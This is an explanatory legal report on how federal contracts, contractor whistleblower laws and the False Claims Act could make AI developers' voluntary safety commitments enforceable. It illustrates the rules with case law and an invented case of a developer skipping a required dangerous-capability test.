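# Federal contract terms and False Claims Act suits as ways to enforce AI safety commitments

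## How a voluntary safety promise becomes a federal contract duty

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make promises about how they will test, secure, deploy or pause their models. These safety commitments are mostly voluntary, and in the United States a company that breaks one usually breaks no law. That can change if a federal agency writes the promise into a contract and pays the developer under it. Two kinds of law may then apply, neither specific to AI. The contractor whistleblower statutes forbid a company from punishing an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing related to a federal contract. The False Claims Act lets the government, or a private person suing on its behalf, recover money from a company that knowingly sent a false bill.

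Federal buying of AI has grown enough for this to matter in practice. Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, put the potential value of federal AI contracts at about $356 million in fiscal year 2022 and $4.6 billion a year later. *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm O'Melveny, describes federal spending on AI as approaching $10 billion. That figure can't be compared directly with the first two, because potential contract value is not money spent.

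### Why breaking the promise is usually lawful

A company's legal duties come mostly from statutes, regulations and contracts, and a statement on its website is none of these. Suppose a developer announces that it will test whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon, then skips the test for one model. Customers may be angry and newspapers may report it, but nobody contracted for the test and no federal statute requires it.

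Congress could supply the statute but has not yet done so. In March 2026, O'Melveny's lawyers found no comprehensive federal scheme for regulating AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the bills members had proposed by mid-September, including the Frontier Act, which would require audits of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, also from September, reported little indication that a gridlocked Congress would pass any of them.

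On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made their safety promises to the government in writing this time, but the accord does not turn those promises into contract duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it is not a new AI law.

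Even without a government contract, a company's safety claims and promises can sometimes have legal consequences. A company that lies about its product may break consumer-protection or securities law, and O'Melveny cites federal actions against firms that overstated what their AI could do. Those cases depend on a misleading statement, though, so a company that sincerely promised a test and later dropped it has a decent defense. In California, a 2025 AI safety law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so at least some broken promises there are violations.

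A safety term is a safety commitment, or a similar duty, that a company and a government body have written into an agreement. The wording may be identical to a promise on the company's website, such as a promise to test a model. Once the promise is in the agreement, the government body can insist on the test and, if the agreement is a purchase, is paying for a service that includes it.

### What this means for the employee

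A company's own employees are the people most likely to notice that it skipped a safety test. Most American employees work at will, so their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower statutes make exceptions, but they generally protect only people who report violations of law, not those who report acts that are reckless but lawful.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their objections that the risks they feared were not yet illegal and that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. One signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk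 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which would deal with this directly, has been before the Senate since May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law or an AI company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it is still pending. California's law already has whistleblower provisions, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. This is why there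 is interest in contracts, which an agency and a developer can sign without a new act of Congress.

### The agreements a developer may sign

"Federal contract" can refer to several instruments, which differ considerably in what they allow. They can be sorted by whether federal money goes to the developer and whether they fall under the procurement rules, chiefly the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases.

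Whether the government pays the company matters most for the False Claims Act, because a company that never requests payment has sent no bill that could be false. Whether the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) applies affects how a safety term gets into the agreement. Much of the text in a FAR contract comes from standard clauses, while the parties to other agreements have to negotiate each clause.

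| Agreement | What it is for | Does federal money flow to the developer? | Does the FAR apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Buying goods or services for the government's own use | Yes | Yes |
| Other transaction agreement | Research, prototypes and follow-on production, mostly for defense | Usually | Generally no |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Supporting work that serves a public purpose | Usually | No |
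| Cooperative research agreement (CRADA) | Joint research with a federal laboratory | No | No |
| Unpaid memorandum | Recording an intention to cooperate | No | No |

The ordinary case is a procurement contract, which the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* directs agencies to use when the main purpose is to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use" of the government, such as chatbot licenses for an agency's staff. The same title reserves grants for transferring something of value to support a public purpose, such as a model safety study that the agency wants done but will not use itself. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work.

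The defense department uses other transaction agreements to develop prototypes, often with companies that do not normally work for the government and dislike its paperwork. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". They are therefore as free to include a strict safety term as to omit one. The report puts the department's commitments under these agreements at more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) records that in July 2025 the department gave four leading AI companies agreements with ceilings of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the department may spend, so the companies may receive much less.

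The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* expressly distinguishes a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) from a cooperative agreement. Under a CRADA, the federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, "but not funds", to the outside partner, though the partner may pay the laboratory. A CRADA suits an arrangement in which a developer lets government scientists test a model, but it is an awkward basis for a False Claims Act suit because the laboratory gives the developer no funds. An unpaid memorandum is a weaker basis still, since it may record only what each side intends to do.

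A developer can also receive federal money indirectly, by selling its model to a company that holds the government contract. That contractor can pass a safety term down to the developer in what lawyers call a flow-down. O'Melveny's lawyers warn that a developer with no government contract of its own can face a False Claims Act suit if it knows that federal requirements apply to its product and causes the contractor to submit a false claim.

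### From promise to enforcement in five steps

For a safety commitment to end up with legal force by this route, five things have to happen.

1. **The promise enters an agreement.** An agency and a developer write it down as a duty of the developer.
2. **The developer breaches it.** It fails to do what the text requires, which may be less than what the press release promised.
3. **An employee learns of the breach.** He or she has to know both what the company did and what the agreement requires.
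4. **The employee reports it.** The choice of recipient matters, because the whistleblower statutes protect reports to some people and not to others.
5. **Someone enforces.** The agency may withhold payment or end the contract, the Justice Department may sue, or the employee may sue on the government's behalf.

The first step, getting a requirement into the contract, fails more often than one might expect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 13 federal AI acquisitions and found that vendors sometimes introduced AI features that no agency had specified. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, got a customer-service chatbot this way in a program for tracking building maintenance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to save time when buying an AI tool for local disaster plans. Its officials wanted the vendor to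 test the tool after the award, but found that the contract's terms did not let them require it.

Step three has a less obvious difficulty. The researcher who knows that a test was never run may not have seen the government contract, and the contracts manager who knows the clause may not know what the researchers are doing. This can happen in a large company even if nobody is hiding anything.

### The two statutes

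The civilian contractor whistleblower statute, section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, bars a contractor, subcontractor or grantee from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include gross mismanagement of a federal contract, a violation of law related to one, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The statute does not list a plain breach of contract, so an employee who reports a broken safety term has to show that the report fits one of the listed categories, and has to make it to a recipient the statute recognizes. If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and the head of the agency can order reinstatement with back pay. If the agency refuses relief, or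 210 days pass without an order, the employee can generally go to federal court. No employment agreement can waive these rights, which matters to anyone in Kokotajlo's position. A similar statute, the U.S. Code's *10 USC 4701* (2023), covers defense contractors.

The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers were selling the Union Army fake goods, according to The Hill's *AI companies, meet the False Claims Act*. Under section 3729 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for federal money or property owes the government three times its damages, plus a penalty for each claim. The next section lets a private person, called a relator, sue in the government's name and receive a share of any recovery. This is known as a qui tam suit. Billing the government after breaking a contract term violates the Act only if the breach was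 important enough to bear on the decision to pay and the company knew of it or deliberately avoided finding out.

An employee may need only one of the two statutes. Someone fired for an honest report can win the job back even if no invoice was false, because a reasonable belief is enough. A relator can collect a share of the recovery without having suffered retaliation.

It is still uncertain how far the False Claims Act will apply to AI. O'Melveny's lawyers, who defend companies, expect it to become one of the main tools of federal enforcement in the field. Fina and Suzor, whose firm represents whistleblowers, call federal AI contracts a new frontier for such suits. Their agreement is some evidence for the prediction, though both firms have an interest in attracting clients. Both mostly have in mind vendors that exaggerate how well their products work. It would be harder to make a case against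 a vendor that skipped a safety test but whose product works well.

### An invented case

The following hypothetical case shows how the rules apply. The company, agency and contract are invented.

A developer sells a civilian agency access to its AI model under a procurement contract that requires the developer to run a named dangerous-capability test before every upgrade. The test checks whether the new version could help a user do serious harm, such as mounting a cyberattack. Over the life of the contract, the developer bills the agency $50 million in 24 invoices. It releases one upgrade without running the test and continues to invoice the agency as before. An employee later discovers the omission.

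The first three of the five steps have now happened. The other two depend on what the employee does next and on two facts that the case leaves open: whether anyone who approved the invoices knew about the skipped test, and whether the agency would have refused to pay if it had known.

The result would be very different if the developer had promised the test only on its website, even with the same agency paying the same $50 million. Skipping the test would not breach the contract, and the invoices would look accurate. An employee who reported the skipped test would have to argue that the untested upgrade was a substantial and specific danger to the public, which is much harder to show than a missing test report.

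Suppose instead that the test requirement is in a CRADA with a federal laboratory. A developer that skips the test has broken a signed agreement with the government, but it has sent no invoices, so a relator would struggle to find a false claim. Under a defense other transaction agreement, the developer does submit requests for payment, but the FAR does not apply, so the test would be a duty only if the negotiators had written it into the agreement.

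## Which reports the contractor whistleblower laws protect

The two contractor whistleblower statutes are nearly identical. 41 U.S.C. § 4712 applies to most civilian agencies, and 10 U.S.C. § 4701 applies to the Department of Defense and NASA. Under both, a report is a protected disclosure if the employee reasonably believes the information is evidence of one of five kinds of wrongdoing and discloses it to a recipient on a fixed list. These statutes don't protect a report that fails either condition, however serious the problem.

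Courts have rarely interpreted section 4712. The Fifth Circuit noted in *Beltran v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2026) that courts often rely on decisions about older whistleblower laws when section 4712 cases don't answer a question. One such law is the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees and shares much of section 4712's wording.

### Who counts as an employee

Both statutes cover employees of a contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee or personal services contractor. Neither requires the employee to work on the federal contract. Read literally, they cover a contractor's safety researcher who has never dealt with the government as well as the account manager who sold the agency its licenses. A developer could argue that Congress meant to cover only people doing government work, but the text contains no such condition.

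Independent contractors are in a weaker position because both statutes refer to "an employee". That matters at AI companies, which often hire outside specialists to test models for dangerous behavior.

### The five kinds of wrongdoing

| Wrongdoing | Link to the government in the text | How a skipped safety test might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Gross mismanagement | Of a federal contract or grant | Managers neglected a required test so badly that no reasonable person would defend them |
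| Gross waste | Of federal funds | The agency paid a large sum for testing that never happened |
| Abuse of authority | Relating to a federal contract or grant | An executive arbitrarily ordered staff to skip a test the contract requires |
| Violation of law, rule or regulation | Related to a federal contract or grant | A regulation required the test, or the company knowingly billed for work it had not done |
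| Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | None | The model could help a user cause serious harm |

A broken safety term has to fit one of these five, since a plain breach of contract is not among them.

### What the employee has to believe

The most useful guide is the Eleventh Circuit's *Karen Fuerst v. The Housing Authority of the City of Atlanta, Georgia* (2022). Fuerst was a senior lawyer at the housing authority, which received federal grants. The authority's new chief executive planned to hold up approvals until a building company, Integral, accepted worse terms on an existing deal. Fuerst warned the authority's investment committee that the delay could cost both sides their tax credits and put a federal grant at risk. The authority fired her on March 10, 2017, 18 days before a financing deadline in the grant agreement.

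The appeals court agreed with Fuerst that section 4712 covers employees of grantees, which the trial judge had denied. It also agreed that she didn't have to prove an actual violation. But her belief had to be objectively reasonable, meaning that a disinterested observer who knew what she knew and what she could readily have found out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Whether coworkers share the belief does not settle the question, and a lack of support from them may reflect fear for their own jobs.

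Fuerst lost on this standard. The court held that gross mismanagement means errors so serious that reasonable people could not debate them. The judges wrote that section 4712 "does not permit an employee to blow the whistle before the foul". When Fuerst gave her warnings, the chief executive had only a plan, which the committee had not approved, and Integral might have agreed to the new terms in time.

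This rule suits AI safety poorly, because a warning does the most good before a model's release. An employee who reports that managers are discussing whether to skip next month's test has a weaker claim than one who reports the skipped test after the release, when it may be too late to prevent harm. A final written decision to skip the test would probably strengthen the earlier claim, since Fuerst's difficulty was that nobody had yet decided anything. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, may follow it but don't have to.

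### When a broken safety term is more than a breach

A single test missed through oversight is probably ordinary mismanagement. A claim of gross mismanagement is stronger if the company skipped the test repeatedly or hid the omission from the agency. It is also stronger if the contract requires a named test before every upgrade, because the company then has little room to dispute that it should have run the test. If the contract requires only "appropriate testing", the company can call the dispute a difference of professional opinion, which the court in Atlanta said the statute does not cover.

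Abuse of authority may better fit a deliberate decision. Section 4712 defines it as an "arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority" that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or with the successful performance of the contract. An executive who orders staff to drop a required test to meet a launch date comes close to that description. But the executive could defend replacing the test with one that seemed just as good as a reasonable decision, even if the replacement breached the contract.

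Whether a broken term is also a "violation of law, rule, or regulation" depends partly on where the term came from. Some regulations impose duties on contractors directly, as the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.903 Policy* does by prohibiting them from retaliating against whistleblowers. Other provisions require a contracting officer, the agency official who signs and administers the contract, to insert a standard clause. If the contractor breaks such a clause, the employee can argue that it has also violated the regulation that prescribes the clause, but the contractor can reply that the regulation applies only to the officer.

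The Eleventh Circuit did not have to resolve that argument, because Fuerst had no evidence that the authority had violated any rule. An employee needs only a reasonable belief, which helps where the law is unclear. But the court expected Fuerst to interpret "gross mismanagement" correctly, so judges may be less forgiving of mistakes about the law than of mistakes about the facts.

Usually, no regulation requires a safety term that an agency and a developer negotiated for a single contract. An employee who reports a skipped test may therefore have stronger protection if they also report that the company billed the government for it. Knowingly charging the government for work that the company did not do can violate the False Claims Act, and the invoice ties that violation to a federal contract. The category also includes violations during the competition for a contract and its negotiation,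 so it could cover an employee who reports that the company lied about its testing to win the award.

### Danger to the public

The danger category is the only one whose wording isn't tied to federal contracts or money, and section 4701 puts it in its own subparagraph. The natural reading is that an employee of any federal contractor may report a danger from a product the government never bought. On that reading, a developer with one small chatbot contract could not lawfully fire a researcher for telling a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger from an unreleased model.

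The Eleventh Circuit refused to let section 4712's title, which refers to "contractor protection", narrow the text. A company that wants a narrow reading has a better argument in the complaint procedure. Under section 4712, the employee complains to the inspector general of the agency "involved", which suggests that some agency has a connection to the matter. An inspector general whose agency bought only chatbot licenses might doubt that their office should handle a complaint about a different model. Section 4701 avoids part of this problem by naming the inspectors general of the Defense Department and NASA.

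The harder condition to meet is that the danger must be "substantial and specific", which neither statute defines. A general fear that advanced AI may escape human control is unlikely to qualify. An employee who has seen a model give working instructions for a pathogen, and knows that the company is releasing it without a filter, has a much stronger case. The missing test alone is weak evidence, because it shows only that nobody has measured the danger. Results from an earlier version of the model, or from a partial test, could make up for this. The rule against early whistleblowing should apply less strictly here, because a danger concerns harm that hasn't happened yet, but speculation still wouldn't qualify.

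### Who may receive the report

The list of recipients is the same in both statutes, apart from the agencies they name:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
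- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

An employee who starts a court case about fraud on a federal contract, or gives evidence in one, also makes a protected disclosure. That would include a qui tam suit. The False Claims Act also has its own provision against retaliation.

It is hardest to tell whether the laws protect reports made inside the company. A report to a compliance officer or internal investigator clearly qualifies, but a report to an ordinary supervisor may not. The housing authority argued that Fuerst had reported only to the alleged wrongdoers, and the Eleventh Circuit left that question open. In *Beltran*, an aircraft quality inspector had emailed his department's director. The Fifth Circuit only assumed that the email was a protected disclosure and ruled against him on other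 grounds.

A contractor's employee who reports a skipped test to the right agency could still be left without protection if the recipient has no responsibility for the contract. A federal scientist who evaluates AI models, for example, may understand the report better than anyone else but have no such responsibility.

The law still protects employees who report to Congress, although a new executive order may make companies nervous about such reports. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), President Trump signed an order on November 20, 2026 that requires contractors to notify the White House and their agencies immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold material that officials consider privileged. The order doesn't mention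 employees and cannot override the statutes, but a manager who misreads it might still punish an employee for talking to a congressional committee.

The laws also leave a gap for reprisals that the government itself orders. A contractor may not punish an employee at an official's request unless the request is a directive that leaves the contractor no choice and is within the official's authority. In May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631 to protect whistleblowers when a federal employee orders the reprisal, according to Congress.wiki (2026). FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that the House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, which leaves out intelligence contractors. A July text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would replace "employee" with "protected individual" and protect people who refuse an order to break a law related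 to a contract. On November 30 the House debated the Senate's bill but postponed the vote after a member objected that there was no quorum, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

### From complaint to court

An employee can't go straight to court, and each stage before it has a deadline.

1. **Complaint.** The employee has three years from the reprisal to file it.
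2. **Investigation.** The inspector general has 180 days to report, and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees. He or she may dismiss a complaint that is frivolous, alleges no prohibited reprisal, or repeats one that another proceeding has already addressed.
3. **Decision.** The head of the agency has 30 days after receiving the report to grant or deny relief.
4. **Lawsuit.** If the agency head denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee may sue the company in federal district court. After an extension, the employee must wait until 30 days after it ends. The court considers the case afresh, and either side may demand a jury.

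The employee has two years to sue once this right arises. An employee who agrees to the longest extension may wait 390 days before going to court. The inspector general generally has to keep information about the employee confidential. But the employee is unlikely to stay anonymous, because the inspector general may disclose what the investigation requires and the company receives the final report.

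HRD's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* describes how slow this can be. A worker named Ikome alleged that the contractor CSRA had fired him for reporting its misconduct in dealings with the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's inspector general asked for the extra 180 days, and Ikome eventually sued to obtain the overdue report, but a court dismissed that suit in 2026. When an inspector general is late, the statutes let the employee sue the company, and the two-year limit runs even if the inspector general never finishes.

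Complaints do sometimes succeed at the agency stage. In September, the Department of Energy (2026) granted relief to a man whose employer, TFE, had fired him. The department's inspector general had found that TFE's managers knew of his protected disclosures and dismissed him because of them.

### Proof and remedies

The rules of proof favor the employee, at least on paper. The employee must show a protected disclosure, a punishment such as dismissal, and that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, even if not the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

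Lockheed Martin met that standard in *Beltran*. It had suspended the inspector for insubordination a month before his email, suspended him again two months after it, and fired him that May. The Fifth Circuit weighed the company's evidence, the decision-makers' motives, and how the company treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle. Beltran had refused direct orders twice in four months and had a long disciplinary record, and Lockheed had suspended another inspector for the same conduct. The opinion is unpublished, so it carries limited weight as precedent, but it shows how an employer can win. An AI developer might similarly say that it fired a researcher for copying confidential files. That defense would be more convincing if the company had also fired people who copied files but had reported nothing.

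The agency head can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay, pay other compensatory damages, and reimburse legal costs. If the company disobeys, the agency has to seek enforcement in court, where a judge may add exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. The company has 60 days to appeal, and the order stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. The back pay, compensatory damages, and reimbursement make up for what the employee lost, and none of the money is a reward for the report.

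### Waiver, arbitration and notice

Under both statutes, no agreement, policy, form or condition of employment can waive these rights. This applies to severance agreements as well as contracts signed on the first day of work. According to a fact sheet from the U.S. House of Representatives' whistleblower office, an employer may not use an internal confidentiality agreement to prohibit whistleblowing, and federal money cannot fund a contract that requires employees to give up these rights. A general confidentiality agreement can still restrict disclosures to people who are not on the list.

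Neither statute mentions arbitration, the private process that many employment agreements require instead of a lawsuit. An employee can argue that a jury trial in federal court is one of the rights no agreement can waive. The company can reply that an arbitrator may award the same remedies, so the employee has given up only the right to have a court hear the claim. The company probably has the stronger argument, because Congress has explicitly banned forced arbitration in other laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for people who report securities fraud.

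Agencies must make sure that contractors inform their employees of these rights in writing, in the main native language of the workforce. Most federal contracts contain a clause requiring this notice.

### Intelligence work and other agreements

Neither statute applies to intelligence agencies. The statutes also don't protect a disclosure by an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if it relates to the agency's activities or if the employee discovered the information while providing services to the agency. Because the exception depends on the disclosure, the statutes can still protect other disclosures by employees of a developer that sells to both an intelligence agency and a civilian one. Separate laws cover intelligence contracts, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' fact sheet. Section 4712 also gives no new right to disclose classified information, so an employee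 with classified evidence can disclose it only to someone whom other law allows to receive it.

Whether these laws cover other transaction agreements is unsettled. Section 4701 defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency" and doesn't mention these agreements. An employee can argue that a signed agreement to deliver a prototype for money is a contract in any ordinary sense, but the company can respond that Congress created other transactions to be something other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The employee's argument has slightly more support when the agreement is with a civilian agency, because section 4712 leaves "contract" undefined and the Eleventh Circuit endorsed a Fifth Circuit ruling that the section applies to "any federal contract or grant".

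The argument is even harder to make for a CRADA, because the company receives no federal money under it. But many developers sign several kinds of agreement at once, and one that also holds an ordinary procurement contract is a contractor. Its employees could then rely on the danger category when they report what they learned under the CRADA, if courts read the category as broadly as its words allow.

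### Three reports by the invented employee

Section 4712 applies to the employee who discovered the skipped test in the invented case, because the developer's customer is a civilian agency. If the employee first emails a manager who handles compliance complaints, the email is likely to count as a protected report, especially if it mentions the contract and the invoices as well as the test. If the manager instead runs the research team and ordered the test skipped, the company will argue that the email went to the wrong person. Sending the same email to the compliance office would remove most of that risk.

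A report to the contracting officer is much safer, because that official manages the contract. The employee should identify the test, the upgrade and the invoices that followed the upgrade. Even if the agency had quietly agreed to drop the test, the report would still be protected if the employee did not know this and could not readily have found out.

Section 4712 does not protect an employee for telling a journalist, even if the information is true and the public needs to know it. An earlier report to the contracting officer would still be protected, but the company would say that it fired the employee for the leak. The employee would then have to show that the report to the agency contributed to the dismissal. If the employee showed this, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee for the leak alone.

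## When a broken safety term makes an invoice a false claim

A contractor that breaks its contract with a federal agency has usually not committed fraud. The agency can withhold payment, demand the missing work or end the contract, and the matter normally stops there. The False Claims Act applies only if the contractor also deceived the government about its money. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 2016 in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, the leading case on the subject. Crowell & Moring's *Materiality Rules Escobar Changes the Game* (2017) quotes the Court's warning that the Act is not for punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract". Arnold & Porter (2018) describes a later case in which a court similarly held that "cost overruns, without more, do not amount to fraud."

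In an ordinary case over an invoice, section 3729, the U.S. Code's *False claims* section, requires the government or a relator to establish four elements:

- **Claim.** The company asked for federal money or property.
- **Falsity.** The request was false or misleading.
- **Scienter.** The company knew this, or was reckless or deliberately ignorant about it.
- **Materiality.** The falsehood could have influenced the decision to pay.

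### What counts as a claim

Section 3729 defines a claim as a request or demand for money or property, "whether under a contract or otherwise". A request to a federal officer, employee or agent qualifies. A request to a contractor, grantee or other recipient qualifies only if the money is for use on the government's behalf or to advance a government program, and the government supplies or reimburses at least part of it.

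Those conditions matter to a developer that sells its model to a larger contractor instead of directly to an agency. The Supreme Court's decision in *Wisconsin Bell, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025) addresses how much of the money has to be federal. The case concerned E-Rate, which pays 20 to 90 percent of schools' internet charges. The money comes from a fund that telecommunications companies must pay into and that a private nonprofit runs. Todd Heath, an auditor of telephone bills, accused Wisconsin Bell of inflating the subsidies by charging schools more than the program's rules allowed. Wisconsin Bell replied that the fund held only private money, so a request for payment from it could not be a claim.

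The justices unanimously rejected that defense. In the relevant years, the Treasury moved more than $100 million into the fund. About half was overdue contributions that federal agencies had collected, and the rest came from settlements and restitution. These transfers were enough because the statute requires the government to provide only "any portion" of the money. The Court did not decide whether the government also "provides" money that it merely orders companies to pay. Justice Thomas wrote separately that the Court's earlier cases strongly suggest the Act does not cover fraud against purely private bodies with purely private funding.

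A developer's invoice to a defense contractor can therefore be a claim even if the contractor pays part of the price itself, as long as the model is for a government program. It would be harder to argue that an invoice for a chatbot the contractor buys for its own payroll office is a claim.

Requests for payment under other transaction agreements very probably count as claims. A developer that bills the Defense Department for a prototype is asking a federal officer for money, and the statute covers such requests whether made under a contract "or otherwise", so a court need not decide whether the agreement is a contract. That question is unsettled under section 4701, so the employee's position is clearer here. This conclusion rests on the statute's wording and settles only the first element. If the agreement pays a fixed sum for each stage of the work and no stage includes the safety test,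 the relator may struggle to show that a payment request was misleading about the test.

A developer receives no federal money under a CRADA, but the False Claims Act's definition of a claim also covers requests for property. A relator might therefore argue that a request for laboratory equipment is a claim, though such a suit would be unusual.

### Four ways to mislead the government

Lawyers call a claim factually false when a contractor bills for something it never delivered. This is the easiest kind of falsehood to prove. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that bills for gunpowder and delivers sawdust. A developer that lists a safety test on its invoice but never runs it has done much the same.

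In most cases of a broken safety term, the agency will have received a working model, so the relator must instead show that the claim was legally false. The question presented in the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. Escobar* describes legal falsity as delivering the product while breaking a condition of payment. Legal falsity has two forms, express and implied certification. Under separate theories, fraudulent inducement covers lies told before the contract, and the reverse false claim covers lies told to avoid paying money back.

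**Express false certification** occurs when a company states that it has met a requirement when it has not. Suppose the contract calls for a signed statement with each invoice that the developer has completed all required safety tests. A manager who signs it knowing that a test was skipped has made an express false certification. The statement may also violate section 3729's separate rule against false records.

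**Implied certification** covers an invoice with no such statement. A developer might bill for "access to the current model version" and not mention that it skipped the required test before releasing that version. The argument is that the bill would lead the agency to wrongly assume the developer had done what the contract required.

**Fraudulent inducement** means winning a contract by deception, as when a developer promises in its bid to test every upgrade although its managers have already decided not to. A relator can then argue that the deception makes every later invoice a false claim, even if the invoice itself is accurate. It is hard to prove what the managers intended at the time. An email from before the award, saying that the company had no staff for the tests and would not hire any, would be strong evidence. A developer that meant to run the tests but dropped them two years later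 under commercial pressure broke its promise but did not lie to win the contract.

**A reverse false claim** involves money that the company owes the government. For example, a contract might require the developer to refund a tenth of the monthly fee whenever it switches off a named safeguard. A developer that concealed the switch-off to avoid paying the refund would fit the theory. Section 3729 requires an "established duty" to pay, although the amount need not be fixed. A penalty that the agency can choose whether to impose is a weaker basis for a claim.

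### What the Supreme Court decided in Escobar

Before 2016, federal courts disagreed about implied certification. The Seventh Circuit rejected it entirely. The Second and Sixth Circuits accepted it only if the contract or regulation expressly made the broken requirement a condition of payment, while the First, Fourth and D.C. Circuits accepted it even without such express language.

The case that settled the dispute concerned Arbour Counseling Services, a Massachusetts mental health clinic owned by Universal Health Services. According to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016), a young woman died of a seizure after treatment there. Her parents learned that the clinic had employed unlicensed and unsupervised staff, in violation of state regulations. They brought a qui tam suit over its bills to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people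 with low incomes. The trial judge dismissed the suit because he did not consider the staffing rules conditions of payment.

The Supreme Court unanimously accepted implied certification, "at least" where two conditions hold:

1. The claim goes beyond asking for payment and makes specific representations about the goods or services.
2. The company's silence about its breach of a material requirement turns those representations into misleading half-truths.

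Arbour's bills met both conditions. They used payment codes for particular services, such as individual therapy, and anyone who saw the codes would have assumed that qualified people had provided the therapy. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* recounts the Court's comparison with a job applicant who lists "retirement" after his previous jobs but doesn't disclose that he spent it in prison for bank fraud.

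The words "at least" have led to a decade of litigation over whether an invoice can be false without meeting the first condition. The Fourth Circuit thinks it can. Triple Canopy, a security company, billed for guards at an air base in Iraq, some of whom had not met the marksmanship standard in the contract. Its invoices listed only the number of guards and their hours, and the company argued that they made no representation about quality. The court held that anyone reading them would probably assume the guards met the contract's core requirements. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, treated both conditions as mandatory in *US Ex Rel. Scott Rose v. Stephens Institute* (2018).

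This difference could decide an AI case. An invoice for "monthly subscription, 5,000 users" resembles Triple Canopy's bills and might be enough in the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and Maryland. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the relator would want an invoice that describes the product more fully. Naming the model version would help, especially if the contract defines that version as one that passed the test.

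### Would the agency have cared?

Section 3729 defines "material" as having a natural tendency to influence payment or being capable of influencing it. The Court called this standard "demanding", though the definition sounds easy to satisfy, and applied it to every suit under the Act. It refused to treat a breach as material merely because the agency had a right to withhold payment. According to National Law Review's *Materiality Part III*, the test is whether the government would have refused to pay if it had known about the breach.

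Judges consider several kinds of evidence, and none is decisive alone. A clause that makes the safety test a condition of payment helps the relator. Proof that the agency consistently refuses to pay after the same breach helps more. Judges also ask whether the breach was minor or concerned the government's basic reason for paying.

An agency that keeps paying can badly damage the relator's case. Akin Gump's *Three Years After Escobar* explains that the government's payment of a claim in full despite actual knowledge of the breach is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. Regular payment of similar claims despite known breaches also counts against the relator. Benedetto and colleagues describe a case about a cancer drug in which the relator had essentially conceded that the government would have kept paying even with full knowledge, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal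 of his suit.

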